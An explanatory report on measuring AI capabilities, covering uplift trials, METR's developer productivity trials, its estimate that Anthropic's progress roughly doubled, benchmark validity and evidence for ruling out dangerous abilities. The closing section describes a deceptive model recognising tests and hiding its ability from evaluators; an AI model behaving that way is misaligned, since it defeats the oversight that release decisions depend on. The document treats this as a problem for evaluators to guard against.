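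Language models seem to help novices much more when the whole task takes place on a computer. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) found that novices with language models outperformed novices with only the internet, and even experts. According to the review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), the novices with models were 4.16 times as accurate as the internet group across eight sets of tasks.

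One explanation is that laboratory work depends on manual skill and judging by eye, which are hard to teach through text. Both groups in the laboratory trial named YouTube as the most helpful resource. Another explanation is that many novices couldn't use the models effectively or recognise their mistakes. About 40% of the participants with language models never uploaded an image, though those who uploaded more were no more successful at cell culture. Either way, a model's high score on computer tasks is weak evidence about what a novice could do with it in a laboratory.

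### Programmers who were slower than they thought

METR randomised tasks instead of people in its trial of experienced software developers. In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025), 16 developers listed real tasks from projects they had worked on for an average of five years. Each of the 246 tasks was then randomly assigned, with equal probability, to allow or forbid the use of AI. Each developer worked under both conditions, so differences in skill between developers largely cancel out.

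Developers took 19% longer when they could use AI, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39% longer. They had predicted that AI would save them 24% of their time, and after the trial they still believed it had saved them 20%. Specialists in economics and machine learning had predicted savings of almost 40%.

The raw difference was 34%. Developers' forecasts from before the coin flip suggest that the tasks with AI happened to be slightly harder, and adjusting for this reduced the estimate to 19%. Becker and colleagues warn against applying the result to small new projects or unfamiliar code, where AI may well save time.

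METR began a second trial in August 2025 with 57 developers, newer tools and more than 800 tasks. METR (2026) reported separate results for the developers who had returned and those who were new:

| Trial | Developers | Time needed with AI | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| February to June 2025 | 16 | 19% more | 2% to 39% more |
| From August 2025, returning developers | 10 | 18% less | 38% less to 9% more |
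| From August 2025, new developers | 47 | 4% less | 15% less to 9% more |

Neither of the new estimates differs significantly from zero, but the change between the first two rows probably does. The ratio between those two results is 0.69, with an interval from about 0.50 to 0.95 if the reported intervals are 95% intervals and the results are independent. The comparison is rough, partly because the ten developers who returned may not be typical of the original 16.

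### The tasks that developers kept back

METR considers the second trial an unreliable guide to how much AI speeds developers up. More developers declined to take part because they didn't want to do half their work without AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably put off others. Of those who took part, 30 to 50% said they had held back some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. One developer avoided submitting work that would take 2 hours with AI and 20 hours without it.

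Suppose a developer has ten tasks that each take 10 hours without AI. AI makes no difference to six of them and cuts the other four to 2 hours each, reducing the total from 100 hours to 68, a saving of 32%. If the developer keeps three of the four tasks on which AI helps out of the trial, the remaining seven take 70 hours without AI and 62 with it, and the measured saving falls to 11%.

In this example, the coin flip makes the tasks with and without AI comparable, so 11% is the right answer for the seven submitted tasks. But most readers want the answer for all ten, and randomisation can't make the seven representative of them.

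This also limits what METR's intervals can rule out. The interval for the new developers excludes a saving of 20% on the tasks they submitted, but not on their work as a whole. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*, an independent reanalysis, deliberately used high values to explore the possible effect of selection and estimated a saving of about 20%. Selection could therefore hide a substantial benefit, although this estimate does not show that it did.

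Some developers also failed to finish tasks on which they couldn't use AI, and one completed none of them. Others found it hard to report their time because they did something else while an AI agent worked. METR thinks the real speedup from AI is probably larger than it estimated.

Selection had already affected the first trial. One participant wrote in *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study. Some thoughts* that he had not submitted important or daunting tasks that he might have had to do without AI. The true slowdown in 2025 may therefore have been smaller than 19%.

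METR is considering several other designs. It could give everyone the same tasks, which would prevent developers from choosing them but make the work less realistic. It could also randomise people instead of tasks, as Hong and colleagues did. But fewer developers might agree to work entirely without AI, and METR would need more of them for the same statistical power. Shorter trials with better pay might persuade more people to accept the restriction.

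### Results that arrive after newer models

Trials with people take so long that developers may have replaced the models by the time the results come out. The biology trial ended on 22 August 2025, and Hong and colleagues published their paper on 18 February 2026. The models also changed during the trial. Participants got access to GPT-5 about two weeks before it ended and to Claude Opus 4.1 only four days before.

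Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 in the same month as the paper, and on METR's software tasks the model had a time horizon about five times as long as GPT-5's. This gap gives some idea of how much models can improve while researchers analyse a trial, although software ability isn't the same as ability in biology.

More direct evidence came in November 2026, when Rodriguez, Mak and colleagues published *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, an analysis of the trial's chats by the biosecurity organisation SecureBio and the research institute RAND. They found that the models had often given wrong advice, so a lack of practical skill was not the only obstacle. Models from 2026 gave more accurate advice. This makes the 2025 result weaker evidence about current models, though it doesn't show that novices would now succeed, since following good advice still takes skill.

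No randomised laboratory trial of novices with 2026 models seems to have reported results yet. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) describes a larger uplift study that compared an unreleased frontier model with internet access. The study invited more than 7,000 people and obtained 527 usable "red teams" (participants playing attackers), divided among chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. With three experimental groups in each of the four fields, each group averaged only 44 teams, fewer than in the biology trial. If success is rare, comparisons within a single field will have low statistical power.

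One of the biology trial's co-authors, writing for METR (2026), proposes running such trials about twice a year and relying on benchmarks in between. The trial cost $1.9 million and took four people more than a year to organise and run, but he expects later ones to be quicker. Researchers planning later trials can also use its results as a base rate, which Hong and colleagues lacked. His proposal assumes that a developer can still tighten a model's safeguards if a trial later finds a problem. Developers can often do this with a model that runs on their own servers, but not with one that people have already downloaded.

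## Estimating whether Anthropic's progress has doubled

Trials with people go out of date because AI models improve, and the models may now be improving faster. METR spent 12 August to 29 October 2026 inside Anthropic to find out whether this was true of the company's models. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, published on 5 November, METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025.

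The work took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff, who analysed internal data and held about 15 interviews, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They produced several estimates of the new speed as a multiple of the old one:

| Estimate | Value | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark index, Anthropic's models | 1.9 | 1.5 to 2.8 (95% confidence interval) |
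| The same index under other analysis choices | | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| Benchmark index, all developers' models | 1.4 | |
| METR's overall judgment | About 2 | 1.3 or 3 would not surprise METR |

The 95% confidence interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score, as Brinsa (2026) explains in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*. It doesn't account for the choice of models or the assumptions behind the index. METR's overall range is wider because it allows for both, as well as for evidence other than benchmarks and disagreements within the team. That range is a judgment, so the 95% confidence level doesn't apply to it.

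### Putting different benchmarks on one scale

To measure the speed of progress over several years, evaluators need to compare models tested on different benchmarks. A model from 2023 would score close to zero on today's hardest benchmarks, and nobody runs today's models on the easy ones. The Epoch Capabilities Index, designed by Epoch AI, makes the comparison possible by estimating model ability and benchmark difficulty together. METR used Anthropic's own version of the index, the AECI.

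The index assumes that model *m*'s score on benchmark *b* is

$$\text{score}_{mb}=\frac{1}{1+e^{-a_b(C_m-D_b)}}$$

$C_m$ is the model's ability, $D_b$ is the benchmark's difficulty, and the slope $a_b$ determines how quickly scores rise with ability. A model whose ability equals the benchmark's difficulty scores 50%. This is item response theory applied to whole benchmarks instead of single questions, whereas NIST's mixed model worked within one benchmark.

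Here is an invented example with two benchmarks, both with a slope of 1:

| | Easy benchmark | Hard benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| Model A | 50% | Not tested |
| Model B | 73% | 27% |
| Model C | Not tested | 50% |

Model B's log-odds of success are +1 on the easy benchmark and −1 on the hard one, so the hard benchmark is 2 units more difficult. Model A scored 50% on the easy benchmark and model C scored 50% on the hard one, so each model's ability equals the difficulty of the benchmark it took. Model C is therefore 2 units ahead of model A, although they never took the same test. The formula predicts that model C would score 88% on the easy benchmark.

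The comparison depends entirely on model B. If some of the easy questions were in its training data and it would otherwise have scored 50% on the easy benchmark, the two benchmarks would be only 1 unit apart, and so would models A and C. A real index links benchmarks through many models, so it is less sensitive to an error in any one link.

The scores don't determine where the scale starts or how big a unit is. Adding 100 to every ability and difficulty leaves the predicted scores unchanged, and so does multiplying them all by 10 and dividing the slopes by 10. The index's designers must therefore fix two values, for example by setting model A at 100 and model C at 120, which puts model B at 110. Otherwise, the whole scale could shift whenever someone added a model or a benchmark.

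METR's ratio depends on the shape of the curve but not on the choice of anchors, because changing the size of a unit changes the old and new speeds by the same factor.

### How the same scores can show different speeds

Suppose a model solves a task whenever its ability exceeds the task's difficulty. Its score is then the share of tasks whose difficulty is below its ability, so choosing a curve means assuming how difficulty varies within the benchmark. Choosing the logistic curve means assuming that most tasks are of middling difficulty, with fewer very easy and very hard ones.

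Imagine that a company releases one model a year, and the first three score 50%, 73% and 88% on the same benchmark. Whether its progress sped up depends on the assumption:

| Assumed spread of task difficulty | Gain in the second year, compared with the first |
|---|---|
| Even, from the easiest task to the hardest | 0.65 times |
| Logistic | The same |
| Many extremely easy and extremely hard tasks (a Cauchy distribution) | 1.9 times |

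If the hardest tasks are extremely hard, going from 73% to 88% takes a much larger improvement than going from 50% to 73%. Overlapping benchmarks give some information about which curve is right, but often not enough. METR's estimate for Anthropic ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on its assumption about task difficulty, and Brinsa reports that most of the alternative assumptions fitted the data about equally well. Time horizons have a similar problem, since Nguyen and Fithian found that equal steps in human time weren't equally difficult for AI models.

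The problem gets worse as benchmarks saturate. With a slope of 1, an extra unit of ability raises a score of 50% to 73%, but raises a score of 98.2% only to 99.3%. Sampling error therefore has a much bigger effect on the estimated ability when scores are high. On 200 questions, the standard error of the ability estimate is 0.14 units for a model that scores 50% and 0.5 units for one that scores 98%.

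Faulty questions also put a ceiling on the index. If 5% of the answer keys are wrong, a perfect model scores 95%, and the formula places it only about 3 units above the benchmark's difficulty. Later models can't score higher on that benchmark, so progress seems to stop. Harder benchmarks fix this if enough models are tested on both the old and new ones. Bot Mutiny reports METR's warning that Anthropic's benchmarks are increasingly saturated.

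### Fitting two speeds

Once each model has an ability score, evaluators can fit a line that bends at a chosen date *T*:

$$C_j=c+v_1t_j+(v_2-v_1)\max(0,\,t_j-T)+\text{error}$$

Here $t_j$ is the date of model *j*, $v_1$ is the speed before the break and $v_2$ the speed after it. The acceleration is $v_2/v_1$. For METR's main estimate, the break is in October 2025.

That leaves only about a year of data for the new speed. In an invented example, a company's index rose by 10 points a year before the break. Six models follow at equal intervals, the first at the start of the next year and the last at its end, and errors in their scores have a standard deviation of 2 points. If evaluators fit a separate line to these six, the standard error of its speed is

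$$\text{SE}(v_2)=\frac{\sigma}{\sqrt{\sum_j(t_j-\bar{t})^2}}=\frac{2}{\sqrt{0.70}}\approx2.4\text{ points a year}$$

A fitted speed of 19 points a year would then have a 95% interval of about 14 to 24, or 1.4 to 2.4 times the old speed. Spreading the same six models over two years would halve the standard error.

Uncertainty about the old speed also widens the interval, mostly at the top. The ratio is 2.4 if the old speed was 8 points a year and 1.6 if it was 12. This is probably why METR's interval extends further above 1.9 than below it.

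A single jump can also look like faster progress. Suppose the six models kept improving at 10 points a year, apart from a one-off extra gain of 7 points between the third and the fourth. A straight line fitted to their scores would have a slope of 19 points a year and look like a good fit, since every score would be within 2.6 points of it. But the next year's gain would still be only 10 points.

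It was plausible that Anthropic's progress had doubled. Forecasting AI Futures titled its article on Claude Mythos Preview *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd pointed out that Mythos was a single data point and that an unusually large increase in training compute (the computing power used to train a model) might explain it. Brinsa reports that newer, unreleased models have since made a lasting change more plausible than a one-time jump.

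The estimate also depends on the date chosen for the break. In the example with the jump, placing the break just after the jump would give a new speed of 10 points a year and no acceleration. Analysts who try many dates and keep the one with the biggest change will often find an apparent break even when progress is steady.

Fitting a trend only to models that set records can also make progress appear to accelerate. With errors of 2 points, the higher-scoring of two equally able models will score about 1.1 points too high on average, and the highest-scoring of five about 2.3 points too high. A company that starts producing more models will therefore seem to speed up slightly, even if its models improve at the same rate as before.

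### Models that nobody outside has used

METR's data included three unreleased models, which METR calls Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4. Anthropic finished training them between July and October 2026, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. Models at the end of a trend strongly affect its slope. In the example with six models, adding 2 points to the last one's score raises the speed from 19 to 20.4 points a year.

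Leaving these models out would ignore the most recent evidence, but including them creates a problem with dates. Companies use new models internally before they launch them. If evaluators date older models by launch and newer ones by first internal use, they understate the time between them. A 10-point gain over a year would look like 12 points a year if the later model were dated two months earlier. For unreleased models, METR used the day most Anthropic employees got access, which Brinsa says puts them on the same timeline as the released ones.

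METR had to rely on Anthropic's scores for these models, because it neither requested nor received access to test them.

### Did ability rise as fast as the scores?

The evidence is fairly good that Anthropic's benchmark scores rose faster, but weaker that they rose twice as fast. The confidence interval and all the alternative analyses exclude an acceleration factor of 1, which would mean no acceleration, although a factor of 1.1 would hardly be noticeable.

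The estimate of 1.4 for all developers together is one reason for caution. Bot Mutiny gives two explanations that METR considered. Anthropic's earlier scores may have understated its models' capabilities, which would make the later rise look too steep. Or other developers may tune their models to benchmarks more than Anthropic does, which would make their scores a poor standard for judging Anthropic's progress.

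It is harder to show that general ability has accelerated, because the index measures performance on tasks whose answers software or a language model can grade. Chan and Huamani report in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that METR acknowledged progress on "messy" tasks may not have accelerated as much. The index could also understate the acceleration. METR warned that it has sometimes grown more slowly than the models' impact on real work, according to *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*, uncutnews' German translation of METR's summary.

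In *Research acceleration*, OpenAI estimated how often agents succeeded at real research tasks within the company. On tasks that would take a person two to four hours, the estimated success rate rose from 23% in March to 46% in October 2026. On tasks of four to eight hours, it rose from 13% to 35%. These are large gains, but success rates at two dates can't show whether progress sped up. The rates also varied by type of work, from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing code for the systems that run the models.

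Naam argues from OpenAI's data that ability on real research tasks grew much more slowly from June to October than extrapolations of METR's chart predict. He used little or no data from Anthropic because the company hasn't published equally detailed results, so his argument doesn't directly contradict METR's estimate. But it is a good reason not to assume that a doubling in benchmark performance means a doubling in research ability.

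### How much of the acceleration is due to AI?

METR thinks AI caused most of the acceleration by October 2026, and guesses a share of about 80%. This is the least certain of its conclusions. Nobody randomly assigned some Anthropic teams to work without AI, so METR had to rule out other causes and ask the staff.

It is confident that training compute did not grow faster than before, which rules out the most obvious alternative explanation, but other causes remain possible. One researcher told METR that hiring was probably the biggest factor, and Anthropic's staff disagreed about how much of the speedup came from AI, according to Brinsa.

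The trend breaks in October 2025, but METR believes that causes other than AI probably played a large role in late 2025. If AI accounted for most of the acceleration a year later, either the acceleration had grown or the other causes had faded, and a single slope for the whole year can't show which.

If AI's growing contribution accounts for 80% of a doubling in progress, the additional AI use made progress about 1.7 times as fast, not twice as fast. For example, if progress went from 1 unit a year to 2, AI's growing contribution would account for 0.8 of the extra unit. Had the company kept using AI only as much as it did before, progress would have been 1.2 units a year, and 2/1.2 is about 1.7. This figure leaves out the help researchers already had from AI before October 2025. If that help had made them 20% faster, the total speedup compared with having no AI would be 1.7 × 1.2, or about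 2.

### Staff who feel twelve times as productive

In informal Slack polls, Anthropic's staff said on average that the company's most capable internal model made them about 12 times as productive in October, double what they had reported for Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier. METR treated these answers as very weak evidence because, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), people put little effort into answering and faster individuals don't make the whole company equally fast.

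Even if the answers were accurate, they could be consistent with a doubling of the company's speed. If a research project spends 55% of its time on work that becomes 12 times as fast, and the rest waiting for training runs, it will take 0.45 + 0.55/12, or about half, of its original time.

METR also had earlier reasons for doubt. The developers in its 2025 trial believed that AI had saved them time, although it had slowed them down. When METR (2026) surveyed people about their use of AI, their median estimates were that it made them 3 times as fast but made their work only 1.4 to 2 times as valuable. METR's staff reported the smallest increases in value, possibly because they knew about the earlier trial.

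In its review of Anthropic's February 2026 Risk Report, METR (2026) criticised a staff survey that the company had used to argue that its models were not close to automating research. METR thought the sample was too small and the answer options too coarse. It also found that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a "no".

Counting the code that staff produce avoids the problems of self-reports but has problems of its own. Anthropic reported that its engineers merged 8 times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021 to 2024. In *When AI builds itself*, Anthropic cautioned that this almost certainly overstated the real productivity gain. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, calculated that if the new code is as good and as concise as the old, standard economic models all imply that AI coding agents more than doubled each researcher's output. Others at METR disagree.

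Researchers also need to define a speedup before they can compare estimates. Under the strict definition proposed in Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, a fourfold speedup means that Anthropic would be equally happy to give up AI if its technical staff could instead do everything, including thinking and meetings, four times as fast. A person who writes code 12 times as fast could easily fall short of that standard. The author doubted that AI was useful enough to Anthropic to meet it.

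### Do Anthropic's own estimates conflict with METR's?

Anthropic had published several figures before METR's report:

| When | Source | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| August 2026 | Anthropic's Risk Report | AI speeds up research significantly, but by less than a factor of 2 |
| September | System card for Claude Opus 5.5 | A speedup of at least 1.5 |
| Later in the autumn | System card for Claude Haiku 5.5 | An acceleration of about 1.7 |
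| November | METR, with newer unreleased models | An acceleration of 1.9 |

Zvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* gives the figures from the two system cards. RSI stands for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems develop their own successors. A speedup of at least 1.5 is compatible with both later numbers. The difference between 1.7 and 1.9 comes from the data, since METR added recent models that Anthropic had not released. The 1.7 also lies well inside METR's confidence interval.

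The figures therefore don't show that Anthropic sped up from 1.5 to 1.9 in two months. The estimates of 1.7 and 1.9 also don't independently confirm each other, because they share much of their data, and a mistake in Anthropic's benchmark scores would affect both.

Benzinga (2026) describes the August statement as a comparison with how fast the work would go without AI, whereas METR's 1.9 compares Anthropic's progress with its past progress. Progress could therefore have doubled even if AI made research less than twice as fast, with hiring or better methods contributing the rest.

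However, Anthropic's private version of the August report was less definite than the public one. Brinsa reports that Anthropic's central estimate was just below 2 and that the company considered a factor above 2 plausible. METR calculated from one of the private indicators that progress had accelerated by a factor of 1.97. The data are too uncertain to distinguish this from 2, and METR thought "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

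The distinction matters because Anthropic's safety policy uses thresholds for how much AI speeds up research. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the models Anthropic had on 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought they might plausibly have crossed the company's early warning threshold.

### What readers can't check

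Anthropic had the right to redact anything in METR's report that wasn't already public. METR submitted about 100 pages, and Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR could say where a redaction affected its conclusions, and it published a table of the evidence it could and couldn't discuss. According to Bot Mutiny, the missing material includes estimates of algorithmic progress, important intermediate measures, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts.

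Estimates of algorithmic progress would be especially useful because they measure how much less computing power a company needs to reach the same performance as before. Without relying on a saturated benchmark index, they could show whether the company's research had sped up. Readers can't see whether these estimates agreed with the 1.9. They also can't check how METR arrived at 80% for AI's share, or examine its finding that no significant bottleneck would hold back progress over the next 12 months. METR isn't confident in that finding, because its view of the bottlenecks changed several times as it received more information.

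Independent experts might have drawn other conclusions from the same material. METR says that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organisations were unsure how to combine it. According to Zvi, METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration, so the evidence was apparently strong enough to change their minds. That makes their conclusion more credible, but readers have to trust METR's judgment on how strong the evidence was.

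METR disclosed several facts that help readers decide how far to trust it. It took no payment from Anthropic but received free use of its models. One team member had been discussing a job with Anthropic and turned down an offer. A colleague without that conflict reviewed this person's work. METR also noted that it could lose access to companies in the future if it criticised redactions. Halfway through the study, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between capabilities and safety. METR had not yet reached any conclusion about this split.

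Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, defended the redactions in a statement reprinted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that they make METR's work harder to check, but argued that the details are commercially sensitive and could show other companies how to speed up. This concern is reasonable for research methods, but it applies less to the benchmark scores and dates of older models, which are enough to test other break dates and curves. McCandlish said that Anthropic would publish its own analysis of its speed within weeks.

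## What evaluation reports can claim

METR's study of Anthropic began with benchmark scores and ended with a judgment about how fast the company's models were improving in general. Evaluation reports often go from a score to a broader claim like this, and each step needs evidence that the score can't provide. Suppose a model solves 180 of 200 programming tasks. A report could make four different claims about it:

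| Claim | What evaluators need besides the score |
|---|---|
| The model solves 90% of these tasks | Correct marking, checks for cheating and repeated runs |
| It is good at programming | Tasks that represent the whole field and that the model hasn't seen |
| It can do a programmer's work | Results on real work, including unclear requests and costly mistakes |
| It is safe to release | Tests of dangerous abilities, evidence that the safeguards work, and an estimate of the harm if both are wrong |

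A model could be good at programming and still do a job poorly because it misunderstands what customers want. A model's high programming score can even be a reason against releasing it, since the same skill may make it better at writing malware.

### Does the benchmark measure what its name suggests?

Evaluators who claim that a model is good at programming or reasoning need a test with construct validity, meaning that it measures the ability they say it measures. For *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), 29 experts reviewed 445 articles that introduced language model benchmarks at leading conferences between 2018 and 2024, and answered the same questions about each article.

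Of the articles reviewed, 78.2% defined the ability their benchmark was meant to measure. But nearly half of these definitions were contested, as with "harmlessness", so only about 41% of all the articles gave a widely accepted one. Only 16.0%, or about 71 articles, used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. About half (53.4%) offered evidence that their benchmark was valid, and fewer than one in ten benchmarks used complete real-world tasks.

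These percentages are approximate. When two reviewers read the same 46 articles, their agreement averaged 0.52 on a scale where 0 means chance and 1 means perfect agreement. For a yes-or-no question, this corresponds to agreeing about 76% of the time. The paper is also inconsistent about how many benchmarks used convenience sampling. In one place, 27% is the total. In another, the 27% is in addition to the 12.3% that used nothing else, which would make the total 39%. The review also leaves out benchmarks that companies released without peer review.

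Bean and colleagues make eight recommendations and apply them to GSM8K, a popular benchmark of school mathematics word problems intended to measure multi-step reasoning. The model gives a short answer to each problem, which counts as correct only if it matches the answer key exactly.

A problem of this type might read, "Ana has 3 boxes of 12 pencils and gives away 7 pencils. How many are left?" The model has to understand the text, work out that it should multiply and then subtract, and do the arithmetic. If it plans correctly but calculates 3 × 12 as 38, it gets no credit for its reasoning. The score therefore combines three abilities, although the benchmark's creators were mainly interested in one.

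| Recommendation | How GSM8K compares |
|---|---|
| Define the ability | Clear definition, but reading and reasoning aren't measured separately |
| Measure only that ability | Arithmetic mistakes also lower the score |
| Choose representative items | Varied problems that people checked, but no reworded versions |
| Acknowledge the limits of reused data | All the problems were new |
| Prepare for contamination | No secret items, and models do worse on new problems of the same kind |
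| Use statistics | Large sample, with standard deviations over several runs |
| Analyse the errors | No analysis |
| Justify the benchmark's validity | Comparison with other mathematics problems, but not with reasoning in general |

The creators gave their own model a calculator to reduce the effect of arithmetic mistakes. Bean and colleagues would rather have every model write an expression such as 3 × 12 − 7 and let software calculate the answer, so that scores don't depend on which models were given a calculator.

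Some researchers conclude that GSM8K is generally valid as a test of school mathematics, although contamination has probably raised scores over time. A claim about logical reasoning would need further evidence, such as results on reasoning problems without numbers.

A good exam for people may not be a valid test of a language model. Students take AIME, a mathematics competition, without a calculator, so its writers choose numbers that are easy to work with. A high AIME score therefore wouldn't predict how well a model handles larger numbers. This matters little when testing people, but handling larger numbers is a known weakness of language models.

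### From benchmarks to real work

Benchmark tasks are usually well defined, self-contained and easy to check. Understanding AI points out that tasks at work depend on one another and on other people, and that it may not be clear what needs doing. METR acknowledged, in a list that Witkin quotes, that few of its original tasks penalise mistakes heavily or require the model to use a limited resource efficiently.

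Even a high success rate can be too low for some jobs. Researchers at Princeton University suggest that an agent with 90% accuracy may be suitable when a person checks its work but not when it acts alone. If it processes 1,000 refunds unchecked, 100 customers may get the wrong amount. When the researchers read transcripts from a customer-service benchmark, wrong charges and refunds were the models' most common rule violations. An accuracy score alone would not have shown this, because a wrong refund and a badly formatted reply lower it equally.

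The more open-ended tasks that METR added in November 2026 address part of the problem. Models did worse on tasks that require judgment than on coding, but those tasks are also harder to mark because experts may disagree about whether the work is good. Evaluators can measure this disagreement by having two experts mark the same work separately, without telling them whether a person or a model did it.

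It would help if evaluators could predict from a task's features whether a model will succeed. *Exploring the capabilities spike with METR's time horizon* used METR's transcripts to test several explanations for why AI agents are much better at some tasks than others. It found little or no support for any of them, though its author attributes this mostly to limitations of the data and method. For now, companies that want to know how well a model will do their work have to test it on that work.

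OpenAI and Google have published such measurements from inside their companies. In *The Real World vs the Graphs*, Naam uses them to argue that benchmark time horizons greatly overstate what models can do. He calculates that models succeed 80% of the time on research tasks that take a person about 16 minutes at OpenAI and about 9 minutes at Google. His benchmark-based estimates are about 9 hours and 6 hours, which are 33 and 41 times as long.

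Naam extrapolated those 9-hour and 6-hour figures from the Epoch Capabilities Index, using a rule of thumb that five extra points double the 80% time horizon. METR did not measure them. The longest 80% horizon he cites from METR's chart is 4 hours, for Claude Mythos Preview. That is 15 times OpenAI's 16 minutes, so the extrapolation can't explain the whole gap.

Part of the gap may come from how each organisation defines the length of a task. METR's contractors were new to their tasks, and Naam cites an estimate that a specialist could be up to ten times as fast. If OpenAI and Google base their task lengths on their own specialists, correcting for this could shrink the gaps from 33 and 41 to about 3 and 4.

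Real tasks can also fail for reasons unrelated to the model's ability. A researcher may ask for something vague or impossible, or a tool may break. Naam raised OpenAI's figure to allow for these cases and says the adjustment hardly affects his conclusions.

The choice of success rate matters more for his claim that progress on real tasks is slow. Naam compares horizons at 80% success. The success rates that OpenAI reported for tasks of two to four and four to eight hours allow a rough calculation at 50% as well. If we take the geometric midpoint of each range, METR's logistic curve gives these horizons:

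| | March 2026 | October 2026 | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% horizon | 51 minutes | 2 hours 13 minutes | 2.6 times |
| 80% horizon | 13 minutes | 16 minutes | 1.3 times |

At this rate, the 50% horizon would double about every five months, but the 80% horizon would double only about every 19 months. The same data could therefore support a headline about rapid or slow progress. Models became much more likely to complete long tasks, but their reliability on short tasks apparently improved less.

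The 80% horizons in this table are less certain than the 50% horizons, because both success rates used to calculate them come from much longer tasks. If October's success rate on tasks of two to four hours had been 48% instead of 46%, the 80% horizon would be 26 minutes instead of 16, while the 50% horizon would rise only to 2 hours 33 minutes. The 80% horizon closely matches Naam's 16 minutes partly by luck, since his figure includes an adjustment that this calculation leaves out.

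Changes in how people use the models could also hide progress. Researchers who come to trust a model may give it harder tasks of the same length, so its success rate stays the same even though it has improved. Companies could check for this by running each new model on a fixed sample of old requests.

Naam's evidence is a good reason not to treat a 12-hour benchmark horizon as 12 hours of a researcher's work. It is a weaker reason to think progress on real tasks is slow, because that conclusion depends on the success rate and perhaps on a changing mix of tasks.

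### Why inability is harder to show

A model may fail a test because the harness is poor or because it recognised the test, rather than because it lacks the ability. Apollo Research (2026), which studies deception by AI models, warns that a deceptive model that can recognise tests could appear harmless in them and behave differently once people use it.

A claim that a model can't do something dangerous needs strong elicitation, which means the evaluators should work at least as hard to get good results from the model as the people they are worried about would. If criminals could give the model better tools or let it try for a week, a test that stops after an hour is weak evidence of what they could achieve.

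Evaluators should also test tasks that are easier than the act they fear. If an attack requires the model to complete step *X*, then

$$P(\text{attack succeeds})\leq P(X\text{ succeeds})$$

A model that can't break into an old, unprotected server probably can't break into a modern, well-defended one. Easier tasks are often shorter and cheaper, so evaluators can run more attempts. But failing one step of an attack rules out the whole attack only if that step is necessary. In AISI's Zero Energy range, a misconfigured router let models skip the outer systems, so failing to break into those systems would not have ruled out a successful attack.

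If the model passes the easier test, evaluators can't conclude that it could carry out the attack. They can only conclude that this test doesn't rule it out, and they need to try a harder one. This happens more often as models improve.

Next, evaluators need an upper confidence limit on the success rate. A limit of 5%, for example, takes 59 failures without a success.

Finally, the claim needs a margin for later improvement, because people will keep finding better ways to use a model after its release, and the gains can be large. The two settings that raised GPT-5.6 Sol's score on ARC-AGI-3 from 13.3% to 38.3% roughly quadrupled its odds of success.

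If *m* is the factor by which better methods might raise the odds, a success rate of *p* in the test could become $p'$:

$$\frac{p'}{1-p'}=m\,\frac{p}{1-p}$$

With *m* at 4, a limit of 5% in the test becomes 17%. To keep the limit at 5% after such an improvement, evaluators would have to show a rate below 1.3% in the test, which takes 230 failures in a row instead of 59. The right value of *m* depends on the task and how much the evaluators have already tried. *m* should be larger for models that people can download, since the developer can't withdraw them if someone finds a better method.

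### Weighing the cost of two errors

An upper limit on the success rate isn't enough for a developer to decide whether to release a model, because the decision also depends on how harmful it would be to wrongly release the model or wrongly withhold it.

Suppose a developer can release a model now or hold it back while it builds stronger safeguards. In this invented example, holding back a harmless model costs \$50 million in lost sales and lost benefits to users. Releasing a dangerous one causes \$5 billion of harm on average. If *q* is the probability that the model is dangerous, *C* the cost of an unnecessary delay and *L* the harm from a wrong release, holding it back is the better choice when

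$$qL>(1-q)\,C \qquad\text{or}\qquad q>\frac{C}{C+L}$$

With these costs, the developer should hold the model back if the probability that it is dangerous exceeds 1/101, or about 1%.

Before testing, the developer thinks there is a 20% chance that the model is dangerous, based on earlier models and other benchmarks. To keep the example simple, a dangerous model succeeds in 10% of attempts at a certain attack, and a harmless one never does. The evaluators run the attack repeatedly and see no successes. Bayes' rule gives the probability that the model is dangerous anyway:

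| Failed attempts | If the test certainly works | If there is a 10% chance that the test hides the ability |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 20% |
| 30 | 1.05% | 3.3% |
| 60 | 0.04% | 2.5% |
| 300 | Almost 0 | 2.4% |

The middle column applies if elicitation is perfect. Thirty failures exclude a 10% success rate with 95% confidence, but they leave the probability of danger just above 1%, so the developer should still withhold the model. After 60 failures, releasing it is clearly better.

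The last column assumes a 10% chance that a dangerous model would fail every attempt because the harness was poor or the model recognised the test. The probability that the model is dangerous then stays above 2.4% however many attempts the evaluators make. After 60 failures, releasing the model has an expected cost of \$124 million, compared with \$49 million for holding it back. To justify release, the evaluators would have to reduce that 10% chance to less than 4%, for instance by having a second team try different tools.

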